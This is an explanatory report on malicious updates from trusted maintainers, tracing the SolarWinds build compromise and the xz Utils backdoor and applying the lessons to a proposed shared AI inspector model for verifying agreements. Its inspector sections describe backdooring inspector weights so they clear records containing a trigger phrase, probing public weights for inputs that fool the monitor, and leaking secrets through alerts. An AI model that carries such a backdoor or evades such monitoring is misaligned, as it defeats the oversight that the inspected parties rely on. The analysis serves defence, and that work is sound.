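# Malicious Updates from Trusted Maintainers, in Software and in AI Inspector Weights

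## How software updates come to be trusted, and what updating an AI inspector would involve

A software update replaces a user's copy of a program with a new version. Computers, phones and industrial machines fetch most updates automatically, and each update runs with the same permissions as the old version. In a supply-chain attack, somebody alters a program before it reaches its users, who then install the altered version themselves. Two cases shaped current thinking. In 2020, an update to SolarWinds' network-management software delivered a backdoor to thousands of customers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour deliberately added to serve whoever planted it. In 2024, a trusted volunteer planted one in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool. Both updates came from the right source and had valid signatures.

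Engineers have developed three main defences against such attacks on ordinary programs: rules that require several people to sign an update, public logs of every release, and builds that anyone can repeat. Some researchers now propose that rival states or companies share an AI system that inspects each of them on behalf of the others, and this system would also need updates.

### From source code to an installed program

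One example is curl, a free tool for transferring data. Its source code, the text that programmers write, is in a public repository that records every change and who made it. Anyone may propose a change, but only maintainers can accept changes and publish releases. In *Don't trust, verify* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes the checks made before a change is accepted. People and bots review each proposal, and more than two hundred automated jobs build and test it. The project also refuses "binary blobs", files of unreadable data that could hide an attack.

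To make a release, Stenberg tags one state of the repository with a version number and runs a script that packs it into a release tarball, an archive of source files. Packing is already a build, the process that turns source code into an artifact, which is the finished file that users install. Under SLSA's *Build* terminology, part of an industry specification for supply-chain security, a ZIP file of source code likewise counts as a package and not as a source, because some process made it from something else. The distinction matters because curl's tarball contains a few files that are not in the repository. Stenberg explains in *How to verify a curl release* (2024) that standard tools generate these files at release time, and that their exact content depends on the versions of those tools. Somebody who reads only the repository never sees them, and the xz attacker exploited that gap.

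Stenberg then signs the tarball. His computer calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. It then uses his private key, which only he should have, to turn the hash into a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

Most people install curl through an operating system such as Debian, whose packagers compile the source and bundle the result, rather than from the tarball. According to the manual for APT, Debian's installation tool, a packager signs each upload. Debian's archive checks that signature, removes it, and records the package's hash in an index. The archive then lists the hashes of the indexes in another file, which it signs with its own key. On the user's machine, APT checks the archive's signature on that file, then the index against its hash in the file,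 then the package against its hash in the index, and only then installs the package.

### Three attackers whom a signature does not stop

Debian's arrangement works well against an attacker on the network between the archive and the user, or one who breaks into a mirror server, because neither has the key needed to make an altered file pass. According to the APT manual, the scheme offers no defence once somebody compromises the master server or the signing key, and trusting an archive means trusting its maintainer, not knowing that its packages are clean. Three kinds of attacker exploit these limits.

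An outsider can steal a maintainer's account. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that in August 2026 attackers took over accounts tied to popular JavaScript libraries and infected more than 1,300 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. The same week, Amazon attributed four other npm attacks to a North Korean group. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet*, pointed to compromised maintainer accounts in those attacks too. A signature catches the crudest version of this attack. If a thief breaks into curl's website and posts a fake tarball, its signature will fail, as curl's *Verify* page explains. But a thief with a maintainer's access to the repository doesn't need the signing key. He can add a malicious change and wait for the real maintainer to package and sign it with the next release.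 Some registries also sign whatever a logged-in account uploads.

An attacker who compromises the build machine can alter a program without touching accounts or source code. At SolarWinds, the attacker installed an implant on the build system that inserted malicious code during each build. The company signed the program after building it, so it unknowingly signed the altered version. Developers would not have found the malicious code by reviewing their own source code.

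A malicious maintainer is authorized to use the signing key, so his signature is as genuine as any other. Stenberg's list of dangers to curl begins with "Jia Tan", the name the xz attacker used, imagined as a skilled and friendly member of the team. The list later includes a team member who is being blackmailed. Both pose the same threat to users, because a person with real authority publishes something harmful. Requiring a second person to review each change does not fully solve the problem. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, lists three threats that the specification does not currently address: two trusted people who collude, a reviewer fooled by a clever change, and a reviewer who approves without looking.

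In a mailing-list message to a curl user, *Re: curl verification* (2026), Stenberg explained that his signature shows only that he made the release. To find out whether he has "gone rogue", or whether somebody has tampered with his tools, the user has to rebuild the tarball and compare it with the published one.

### Three questions to ask of any update

A user who wants protection from all three attackers has to answer three separate questions:

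1. Did everyone receive the same authorised file?
2. Was it made from the declared inputs?
3. Are those inputs harmless?

A signature shows that a keyholder authorised a file, but not that every user received the same one. A keyholder can sign two different files under the same version number and send the second to a single victim, whose signature check will still pass. To rule that out, users need a way to compare what they received. The Go programming language has a shared database of hashes that lets every user confirm that they received the same file as everyone else for a given package name and version.

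Answering the second question exposes an intruder on the build machine. If someone independent repeats the build from the public source and gets a different file, something entered along the way. curl publishes the tool versions and timestamp needed to repeat its build. A match shows that the tarball contains what the repository contains, "nothing more, nothing less," as Stenberg puts it.

The third question is about the content of the source itself, and people can only answer it by reading, testing and analysing the source. Other assurances are easy to mistake for an answer. The SLSA specification, for instance, defines "source integrity" to mean that the source reflects its producer's intent and that nobody modified it after acceptance, so a backdoor intended by the producer satisfies the definition. The malicious maintainer can therefore give every user the same file, built faithfully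 from public source, and still succeed. The account thief can do the same if nobody notices his change in the repository.

### From programs to trained models

In a neural network, most of what corresponds to a program is a file of numbers. The network turns an input, such as a document, into an output, such as a judgement about it, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, often many billions of them. A computer sets them automatically in training by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training corresponds to the build, with the examples, training code and settings as the declared inputs and the file of weights as the artifact. Hashes and signatures work on that file as they do on a tarball,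 but a programmer who opens it finds no line that states a rule or an exception to one.

An inspector model would be a neural network that examines a party's confidential data and reports only breaches of agreed rules. An earlier form of the idea is structured transparency, which means designing systems to release specific findings while protecting the underlying data. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) argued that states could use it to show one another that they are keeping to arms control agreements. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a more concrete version under the heading "confidential monitoring and verification". In this version, organisation A wants to prove something about its work to organisation B without opening its files. The two jointly contract an AI auditor and agree on the questions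 it must answer. The auditor goes through all of A's data and can request material that seems to be missing. It then reports its conclusions and assesses how good its access was and whether anyone tried to distort the result. Both organisations receive the report, and A's data is deleted from the auditor's servers.

This is still a proposal, and no rival powers rely on such a system today. Forethought ranks it the least achievable of the six technologies in the piece, because the useful versions may need to be very reliable. It suggests that developers begin with prototypes and more modest work, such as legal and financial audits. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, saw similar promise in an AI system that both sides trust, since it could check complex properties without leaking secrets. They thought it would depend on favourable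 developments in AI, and that most verification methods needed years of research first.

The 2026 post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents a "basic prototype" in which a language model with public weights runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that keeps its contents private and can prove which code it is running. Both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, steps and outputs, and the plan can restrict the output to a single bit, yes or no. Some attacks on such hardware succeed. Even a perfect seal would guarantee only that the agreed code runs as agreed, so a harmful update that the parties had approved would still run.

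### Five parties and one inspector

Suppose five rival parties, A to E, have agreed not to carry out an AI training run above a certain size without telling the others. Each is a state or company that accepts inspection and relies on the inspection of the other four. Each keeps a copy of the same inspector model in sealed hardware on its own premises and gives it access to the party's computing logs, code and internal messages. If an inspector finds a breach, the other parties get a notice. Otherwise they get only confirmation that the inspection took place.

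The five could not simply freeze the first version. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government evading the limit would do so covertly, for example by spreading one training run over many small sites, and an inspector trained on older cases might not recognise the pattern. Algorithms also improve, so a run below the old limit may eventually produce what once required a larger one, and the parties would then want to rewrite the rule. Freezing the inspector would also give each party unlimited time to look for ways to fool it. As *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out, a party with the public weights can experiment on its own copy until it finds an input that reliably fools the model.

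An update might change any of five things.

| What changes | Honest reason | What a dishonest change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The parties have discovered a new method of evasion and add examples of it | Teach the model that one party's method is ordinary work |
| Weights | Every retraining produces a new set | Carry a backdoor that clears any records containing a chosen phrase |
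| Rule text | The parties have amended their agreement | Narrow a definition so that one party's project falls outside it |
| Reporting threshold | The inspector raises too many false alarms | Suppress breaches for which the signs are weaker |
| Code that runs the model | Engineers repair a fault or support new hardware | Skip certain files, or change the model's answer before it leaves the box |

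A simple formula shows the effect of these changes. Let *x* be the records of the party under inspection, *w* the weights and *r* the rule text. The model computes a score *s*(*x*; *w*, *r*) between 0 and 1, and the code sends a notice if the score is at least the threshold *t*. The inspected party supplies *x*, and updates supply everything else, including the code that compares the score with the threshold. Whoever controls the updates therefore decides which records lead to a notice.

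Some of that control is easy to notice. If an update raises *t* from 0.8 to 0.9, a breach that scores 0.85 is no longer reported, but the change is a single number and treats all five parties alike. The rule text is also short enough for lawyers to read, though small edits can matter a great deal. The prototype's author notes that the same classifier can look for "bioweapon synthesis" or "political affiliation" depending only on the description it receives. A change to *w* is much harder to judge. New weights could produce the old scores on every test the parties think to run, but a score near zero for any records that contain a phrase known only to party C.

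Users of ordinary software sometimes notice that a program has begun to behave strangely. The other four parties would have little chance of that here, because they would hear nothing from a corrupted inspector at C's site, just as they would hear nothing if C were keeping the agreement. They could not check C's records to tell the difference, since the purpose of the arrangement is that they never see them. In Forethought's version the auditor's copy of the data is gone too, so nobody could run a repaired inspector over the old files unless C had kept them and chose to hand them over.

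False accusations would be easier to correct than missing notices. The prototype's design lets a party that the inspector has wrongly flagged appeal by submitting evidence, and that party has every reason to do so, but no one can appeal a missing notice. A commenter on the post observes that false alarms could also leak secrets, because somebody could build a model that raises one only when it finds a particular secret. A limit of one bit a week would cap the leak at 52 bits a year, but a rival could learn from a single bit whether a certain project has begun.

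All three attackers are possible here too. An outsider could steal the account of an engineer who prepares the updates, an intruder could get into the data centre where the inspector is retrained, and one of the engineers could be working for party C. The last possibility is more troubling here than in most software. SLSA's draft offers no direct remedy for a producer who turns malicious. It leaves consumers to find some basis for trust, such as the producer's reputation or legal exposure, in what it calls "a judgement call". A company that doubts a supplier can choose another. But the five parties want an inspector because they do not trust one another, and the people who know enough about each party's operations to retrain the inspector would probably come from the parties themselves.

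## The SolarWinds build compromise

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a suite of network-monitoring tools called Orion, which many large companies and much of the US federal government used. In 2020, Orion updates carried a backdoor that investigators call SUNBURST. They call the implant on the build machine SUNSPOT. In *Cybersecurity* (2022), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributed the hack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

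### Nearly two years inside the company

The attackers had been inside SolarWinds for longer than the company first thought. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gave the day as 4 September. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, describes evidence that the attackers stole credentials and had access to the development environment and internal systems for at least nine months before October 2019. That puts the first intrusion around January 2019 or earlier. SolarWinds did not know exactly how they got in, but thought the most likely routes were an undiscovered flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee.

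Orion's October 2019 release appears to contain changes that the attackers made only to test whether they could get code into a build. On 20 February 2020, they began inserting SUNBURST with an updated version of their tool. SolarWinds released the affected updates between March and June. In June the attackers, still unnoticed, removed their code from the build environment. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020 and wrote to about 33,000 Orion customers the next day.

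### How many customers the attackers reached

Published victim totals differ widely, mostly because they count different things. SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors filed on 14 December, put the number of customers who may have installed an affected version at fewer than 18,000. The company later explained that this figure came from its download records and complained that news reports had treated it as the number of customers hacked. Some of those customers never installed what they downloaded. Others ran Orion on a server with no internet connection, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers.

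For the remaining customers, SolarWinds used a sample of DNS data, the records of computers looking up the network addresses of domain names, to estimate that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but outside accounts give similar figures. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* reported further intrusions at dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies. The figures need not match exactly, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* that it was also investigating ways into victims' networks other than Orion.

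If both of SolarWinds' figures are roughly right, the attackers exploited about one in 180 of the customers who downloaded the backdoor. The rest had a compromised program but little reason to suspect it. So even when thousands of users have run an update for months without noticing a problem, their experience is only weak evidence that it is safe.

### How SUNSPOT changed Orion during the build

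CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* is the main technical account of the implant. CrowdStrike, a security firm that was helping SolarWinds investigate, analysed a copy of the program and worked out what it did:

1. A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the build machine booted. The program had a name like that of an ordinary Windows component, and it disguised its encrypted log as a file from VMware, a common software product.
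2. Once a second, it searched the list of running programs for MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that manages the compiling of a program. Compiling turns source code into a form that a computer can run.
3. When it found MsBuild, it read that program's memory to see which project it was building. It went ahead only if the project was Orion.
4. It calculated a hash of one Orion source file and compared the result with a stored value, to confirm that the file was the version the attackers expected. It also decrypted its own altered version of the file and checked the hash of that.
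5. It made a backup of the original and put the altered file in its place, under the same name. MsBuild then compiled the altered file along with the rest of Orion.
6. When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT put the original back and deleted the backup.

Much of this design served to prevent failed builds, which developers would have investigated and might have traced to a source file that didn't match their repository. SUNSPOT replaced the whole file with a version prepared in advance, which might no longer have fitted the rest of the program if SolarWinds' programmers had edited the original in the meantime. The first hash check detected any such edit, and SUNSPOT would then leave the file alone. The second check stopped it from replacing working code with the garbage that a failed decryption would produce. In either case the attackers would lose a chance to insert the backdoor but would stay hidden.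 They presumably had to keep watching the source code, since any edit to that file would disable the implant until they supplied a new version.

The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings, which flag valid code that looks like a mistake. An unfamiliar warning in the build log could have led a developer to the altered file, so the attackers surrounded their additions with standard instructions that turn warnings off and then on again. SUNBURST started in the background, and the code that launched it discarded any error that occurred during launch, so a fault there was less likely to disrupt Orion.

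The attackers could stop SUNSPOT safely by setting a signal on the machine, which made the implant finish any replacement in progress before it exited. Killing the program halfway through a replacement might have left Orion's source code broken for the next build.

The evidence for this mechanism is strong because CrowdStrike had the implant itself and did not have to infer how it worked from the damage. This one case proves that an attacker can corrupt a commercial product without changing its source repository. The implant is weaker evidence of how the October 2019 rehearsal worked. CrowdStrike's copy has a build date of 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds describes the tool in use from that day as an updated version, so the earlier version may have worked differently.

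### Why the existing safeguards found nothing

Orion's repository was clean throughout, and anyone who inspected the source folder on the build machine after a build would have found the original file back in place. The signature was genuine because SolarWinds signed the program after the build. Customers got the update through SolarWinds's normal release process, so checking where it came from did not help either.

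Experts could not fully reconstruct the attack from the finished files. The security firm ReversingLabs examined the affected software in December 2020 and concluded that somebody had directly modified the source code before SolarWinds compiled and signed it (The Hacker News, 2020). This was true of the source the compiler read, but a compiled file looks the same whether the attackers had changed the permanent repository or a copy that existed for a few minutes on the build machine. Investigators needed evidence from SolarWinds' own systems to tell which one had been changed.

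SolarWinds failed on the second of the three questions to ask of any update, whether the artifact was made from the declared inputs. Nothing in the company's account suggests that it sent special versions to chosen victims. According to the *Form 8-K*, all Orion products downloaded in the affected months contained the malicious code, so customers who compared their copies would have found no discrepancy. The declared source did not contain the backdoor, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. A malicious maintainer, by contrast, puts the harmful code into the declared inputs.

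SolarWinds' customers could not have answered the second question themselves, because Orion's source is private and they could not rebuild it and compare the result. The five parties with a shared inspector would face the same problem if one data centre did all the retraining. An intruder there could replace a file of training examples when the run started and restore it when the run ended. However carefully the other parties then read the declared data, they would find nothing wrong with it, because the weights would have come from different data.

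### How the attack came to light

According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, the security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. No check on the update had uncovered the attack. By November, about five months had passed since the attackers removed their code from the build environment, and more than a year since the rehearsal.

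When SolarWinds went back through its support records, it found two earlier customer incidents that it thought might be related. In the first, it investigated suspicious activity with the customer and two outside security firms, but they did not find the cause. In the second, in November 2020, SolarWinds again did not recognise SUNBURST. The attackers had made such investigations hard by running the operation through servers in the United States and imitating legitimate network traffic. The altered October 2019 release was also a warning in a sense, since anyone able to compare it with a clean build could have found the extra code before the attackers used SUNBURST.

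Much of this account comes from SolarWinds and the firms that worked with it. A trial might have tested parts of it in public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief in 2023, but a judge later dismissed most of the case. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, and its announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), said only that the agency was exercising its discretion.

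The case also gives little idea of how common build compromises are. It became public after the attackers broke into a company whose business is finding intruders. A similar group that chose less watchful victims might never have been caught, so the known cases may be an undercount. SolarWinds feared that similar processes were running at other software companies, and it described its own build system as typical of the industry. But a state intelligence service spent many months preparing this operation, and few groups have that much patience or money.

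### Building the same product twice

SolarWinds made its first repair about six weeks after the disclosure. Its *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) explains that the company added a check to the Orion version it released on 25 January 2021. The check traces the compiled program back to its source files and compares their hashes with those of the files in the repository. This should catch SUNSPOT's file substitution, because the altered file would have the wrong hash. It would be less reliable against an intruder who also controlled the machine that collected or compared the hashes.

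The company moved its build environment to Amazon's cloud by July 2021, then redesigned it more thoroughly so that software creates a fresh environment for each build task and destroys it afterward. SUNSPOT had relied on a machine that stayed in service, where a scheduled task could restart the malware after every reboot. An attacker would now have to get into the system that creates the environments, or break in again for every build.

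SolarWinds's main change was to build each product twice. Developers use a standard pipeline, which compiles the code and signs a record of every step. A second pipeline, called validation, then repeats the build. It is not connected to the internet, and almost no one at the company can access it. Both pipelines store their signed records in a shared database, where staff can check whether the same version of the source produced the same artifacts in each. If SolarWinds had worked this way in 2020, SUNSPOT on one pipeline would have caused a mismatch, so the attackers would have needed to make the same change in both.

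How much harder that would be depends on how separate the two pipelines are, and SolarWinds' descriptions differ somewhat. In May 2021 the company said it was building its software in three different kinds of environment with no overlapping privileges. In the 2022 whitepaper, only two pipelines build the product, and the third runs security checks. The whitepaper also presents the ease of setting up identical environments as an advantage. Identical environments make it easier to get matching results, but they share weaknesses. If both used the same corrupted compiler, for instance, they could produce the same backdoored program and the comparison would pass.

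SolarWinds' 2023 document *Secure by Design* adds that no single person has access to all three environments. But if only two of them build the product, someone with access to those two could alter both builds without breaking the rule. The document also says the company compares the validation and security environments before a release, whereas the whitepaper says it compares the standard and validation environments. The difference may be loose wording, but it leaves outsiders unsure which results have to match.

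The comparison also doesn't fully cover the Windows installers that customers receive. Two builds of the same source can differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in the finished file. SolarWinds removes these differences where it can, but it says that it cannot build the installers identically, so it records each installer's hash and compares the components inside instead. The whitepaper uses the example of a database product written in Java, and argues that this is enough because the components contain all the code that runs. But Windows installers can also run their own commands during installation, so somebody would still have to check that nobody had added any. Orion is a harder case because it is built with MsBuild, and at the time of the whitepaper Microsoft was still working on the setting that SolarWinds wanted for identical builds. By 2023 SolarWinds said that it could build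 "most artifacts" identically.

The redesign also takes some power away from SolarWinds' own engineers, who numbered more than 500 at the time of the whitepaper. The company rejected two popular build services, CircleCI and GitHub Actions, because developers could define every build step in files they controlled, which would let a rogue developer avoid the security checks. In the new system, developers decide how to build their product, but a separate team decides how to check it. This makes the checks harder to evade, but comparing two builds does not detect malicious code that a developer gets into the repository.

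The absence of a second known attack doesn't prove much about the new system either, because the first went undiscovered for so long. It would be better evidence if an outside team secretly altered one pipeline and checked whether SolarWinds blocked the release. The company's 2023 document mentions regular internal audits and penetration tests, some by outsiders, but gives no results.

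## The xz Utils backdoor

An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a helpful volunteer on the xz Utils project and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, the attacker used that access to publish two releases that contained a backdoor.

xz Utils includes a library, liblzma, which other programs load when they need to read or write compressed data. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, had looked after the project since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it. The attacker was after a different program, the OpenSSH server, through which administrators log in to remote machines.

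### From first patch to first release

Russ Cox, then a researcher at Google, reconstructed the sequence of events from public records in his *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The attacker, Jia Tan, sent his first patch, or proposed change, on 29 October 2021. It added a small settings file for text editors. His second, on 29 November, fixed an apparent reproducible-build problem, which could make two builds of the same source differ. This fix made xz slightly easier to verify. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) instead describes the second patch as a change to the test framework. Nobody has reported anything harmful in either patch.

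The pressure on Collin began in April 2022, when an account called Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been merged. On 19 May an account called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do. On 21 June Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. On 29 June Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

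The two complainers were probably fake identities. Cox cites the security journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that when such accounts used Proton Mail, their encryption keys were created at most a few days before their first posts. This is weaker evidence, since a user can generate a new key for an old address.

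Cox thinks the campaign worked. But Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May. By then, Kumar had sent only two of the six complaints that the security firm Kaspersky lists in *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*. Collin already knew he needed help, and Jia Tan was offering it. The emails may only have hurried a decision he was close to making.

By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan had commit access, because on that day he merged a batch of changes into the repository himself. Collin built his last release before the attack in January 2023, and on 18 March Jia Tan tagged and built his first, version 5.4.2. (Przymus and Durieux put his first release in December 2022. They may be counting something different from who built the tarball.)

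Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the repository), 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 events on GitHub, which came to host the project. Most of Jia Tan's changes were to documentation and translations, and only eight commits were malicious. He also announced releases, answered users' questions and handled much of the move to GitHub. Collin had little time for these chores, and several of them gave Jia Tan control over parts of the project. For example, he made himself the contact for bug reports, and in January 2024 he moved the project's website to a place where he could edit it. According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's page about the incident, Collin never gave him access to the original site and repository, so Collin had a safe place to move the project afterwards.

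### How the pieces fitted together

The attacker needed a way to run code inside a program that merely loaded liblzma. In June 2023 an account called Hans Jansen supplied one in patches that offered a plausible speed improvement. The patches used a Linux feature that chooses the fastest version of a function for the computer's processor when a program starts. The code that makes this choice runs before the system locks the table the program uses to look up its functions, so malicious code there can redirect those lookups. Collin reworked part of the change and accepted it. In July Jia Tan switched the feature off in the copy of xz that Google's automated testing service examined. He said the feature was incompatible with the testing tool, which seems to have been true.

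On 23 February 2024 he added the payload, which was precompiled code hidden in two files that looked like test data. A compression library needs damaged files to test how it handles them. Long before he arrived, the project's notes had explained that many of these files were made by hand and that no better "source code" for them existed. Andres Freund, the engineer who found the backdoor, pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files. An inspector model would make it possible to hide malicious data in the same way on a larger scale, because its training set would have to include more examples of cheating than anyone could read closely.

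The test files did nothing without a build script, which Jia Tan included in the tarball released the next day as version 5.6.0. The script was not in the repository, but that was not suspicious in itself, since xz's tarballs, like curl's, normally include some generated files. It was a standard file with some altered lines, and Cox, who analyzes it in *The xz attack shell script* (2024), found the changes fairly plausible at a glance. When a packager built xz from the tarball, the altered lines located the test files, unscrambled the payload in stages, and edited the build instructions so that the payload became part of liblzma.

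This happened only when the build ran on one common type of Linux machine, used the usual compiler, and was producing a Debian or Red Hat style package. A developer who compiled xz for their own use got a clean library. Freund thought the last condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify its server to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, once it is running. The modified server loaded a systemd library, which loaded liblzma. Arch Linux and Gentoo also shipped the infected version, but they don't modify OpenSSH this way, so the backdoor could not reach their servers.

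Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that the server uses to check keys at login. If a connecting computer presented a certificate made with the attacker's private key, the server ran the command in the certificate with full control of the machine, before any login. Everyone else's logins worked as usual, and nobody without the key could trigger the backdoor by testing a server. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) points out that a login leaves a record. The attacker's commands would not have appeared as logins, so clean login records do not prove that the attacker never used the backdoor.

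Everyone received the same file, signed by an authorised maintainer, Jia Tan. Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, as Björn Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list. The tarball contained a script that was missing from the public repository, so it was not made only from the declared inputs. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) argues that comparing a build from the tarball with one from the repository could have exposed the backdoor. The declared inputs were also harmful, because the public repository contained the payload.

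### How Freund found it

People soon encountered defects in the backdoor. On 4 March Valgrind, a tool that checks how a program uses memory, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions at the point where the payload started. Jia Tan published a false fix on 8 March and repaired the payload the next day by replacing the two test files. He said he had made the originals with random data on his own machine, and that a fixed seed would make the new ones easier to reproduce. The next release, 5.6.1, also searched new test files for further scripts, so he could change the attack later without editing the old files.

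On 25 March the Jansen account asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Two more unknown accounts soon supported the request, saying that the new version would fix their Valgrind errors. A fault in the backdoor had caused those errors, and 5.6.1 contained a repaired version of the backdoor. One Debian contributor objected to the way the update was being made, and one of the new accounts replied that fixing the errors mattered more than debating policy. Debian accepted the update on 27 March.

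The next day Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, privately alerted Debian and a list of distribution security teams. In a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he wrote that he had been measuring small differences in speed, for which he wanted the machine otherwise idle, and hadn't noticed anything while logging in. Login attempts with wrong usernames were failing immediately, as they should, but the SSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time. He traced much of it to code in liblzma that his tools could not match to a name, then remembered an odd Valgrind warning from his database tests a few weeks before. The usual version of the story, which Mastronardi (2026) also tells in *Half a Second*, is that he noticed logins taking half a second too long. His disclosure does report a delay of about that length, with a failed login taking 0.299 seconds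 without the backdoor and 0.807 with it.

Freund said that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". He happened to be benchmarking on a development version of Debian that month, and the payload happened to be slow because it searched through long lists of function names in memory. But his skill came from experience. He told the podcast Oxide and Friends that he had worked on PostgreSQL for about 15 years and had spent much of that time on this kind of measurement.

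It was probably luckier that somebody refused to accept the explanation for a symptom than that somebody noticed the symptom. Several people had seen the Valgrind errors, and Jia Tan had an explanation ready that carried a maintainer's authority. Cox calls the false fix an effective misdirection. A better-written payload would have caused neither the errors nor the login delay, and it is hard to name another check in use at the time that would have caught the backdoor soon.

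The attacker may also have made these mistakes because he was in a hurry. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, which would have cut the route to SSH, and systemd accepted the change on 5 March. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, speculated that the attacker knew the change was coming and sped up. The proposal came five days after the first malicious release, so it cannot explain that release's date. If Beaumont is right, the attacker must have noticed one of two mentions of the idea in late January. Another explanation, from Przymus and Durieux, is that he timed the attack for Red Hat's next commercial release at the end of April.

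Freund raised the alert thirty-three days after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached Debian's development branches, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta, but few systems in ordinary use. Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024) reported that the backdoor could have opened millions of servers to attack. Nobody has found evidence that the attacker used it.

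### Which steps the attack needed

*On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques* (Lins, Mayrhofer et al., 2024) divides the attack into five stages: building trust, preparation, injecting the backdoor, deployment and exploitation. It then examines which known precautions might have interrupted the attack. Lins and colleagues wrote within weeks of the discovery and call their analysis preliminary. The attacker could still have succeeded if some of his steps had failed.

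| Step | Did the attack depend on it? | What might have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming a maintainer | Yes. Packagers expected a tarball signed by a maintainer | Vetting of new maintainers, or more help for Collin |
| Adding the function-choosing feature | Yes, for this design | Little, since it looked useful and may have been honest work |
| Hiding the payload in test files | Probably not. The tarball could have carried it, but less discreetly | A rule that scripts generate all test files |
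| Altering the tarball's build script | Yes, for this design | Building from the repository, or automated packing of tarballs |
| Reaching SSH through systemd | Yes, for this target | Removing the dependency, or isolating the library |
| Pressing distributions to update | Probably not. It saved time | Slower adoption of new versions |

Requiring another authorised person to approve every merge, a common precaution that Lins and colleagues suggest, would have protected xz less than it seems. The other person would have been Collin, who was already short of time. The altered build script also never passed through the repository, so the rule would not have covered it.

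Isolation would have been a stronger defense. Android and the main web browsers already run risky components in separate processes with few permissions, and Lins and colleagues propose treating compression libraries the same way. Code in an isolated liblzma could not have rewritten the SSH server's table of functions. But developers would have to redesign each program that uses the library, and the team knew of no general tool to automate this.

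Przymus and Durieux found some warning signs in Jia Tan's behaviour, such as an unusually large investment of time and rapid changes in expertise. They concede that enthusiastic, skilled newcomers often show the same signs. They studied one case with hindsight and had no access to private conversations, so their analysis leaves out the off-list work with Jia Tan that Collin mentioned in 2022.

### Who Jia Tan was

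Nobody had publicly identified the attacker as of July 2026 (FOSS Force, 2026), and Mastronardi argues that the attacker's identity may never come out. Collin promised an article about how the backdoor got into his releases but had not finished it by August 2026.

Much of the early work to identify Jia Tan relied on the time zones recorded in his commits. A message on Openwall's security mailing list (2024) warned that anyone can fake a commit's time zone. Two days later, in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Alejandro Colomar (2024) corrected his own study of the time zones, noting that some of the recent time stamps seemed to come from Collin's commits, which Jia Tan had reapplied. The attacker may also have used a connection through Singapore, but it turned out to be the exit of a commercial service that hides users' locations.

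Kaspersky's researchers noticed that the malicious commits fell outside Jia Tan's usual working hours and proposed three possible explanations. A small team could have run the whole operation, or one person could have played all the characters. The third possibility was that Jia Tan was a genuine volunteer until somebody took control of him in early 2024, and that Kumar and Ens were real users who happened to complain.

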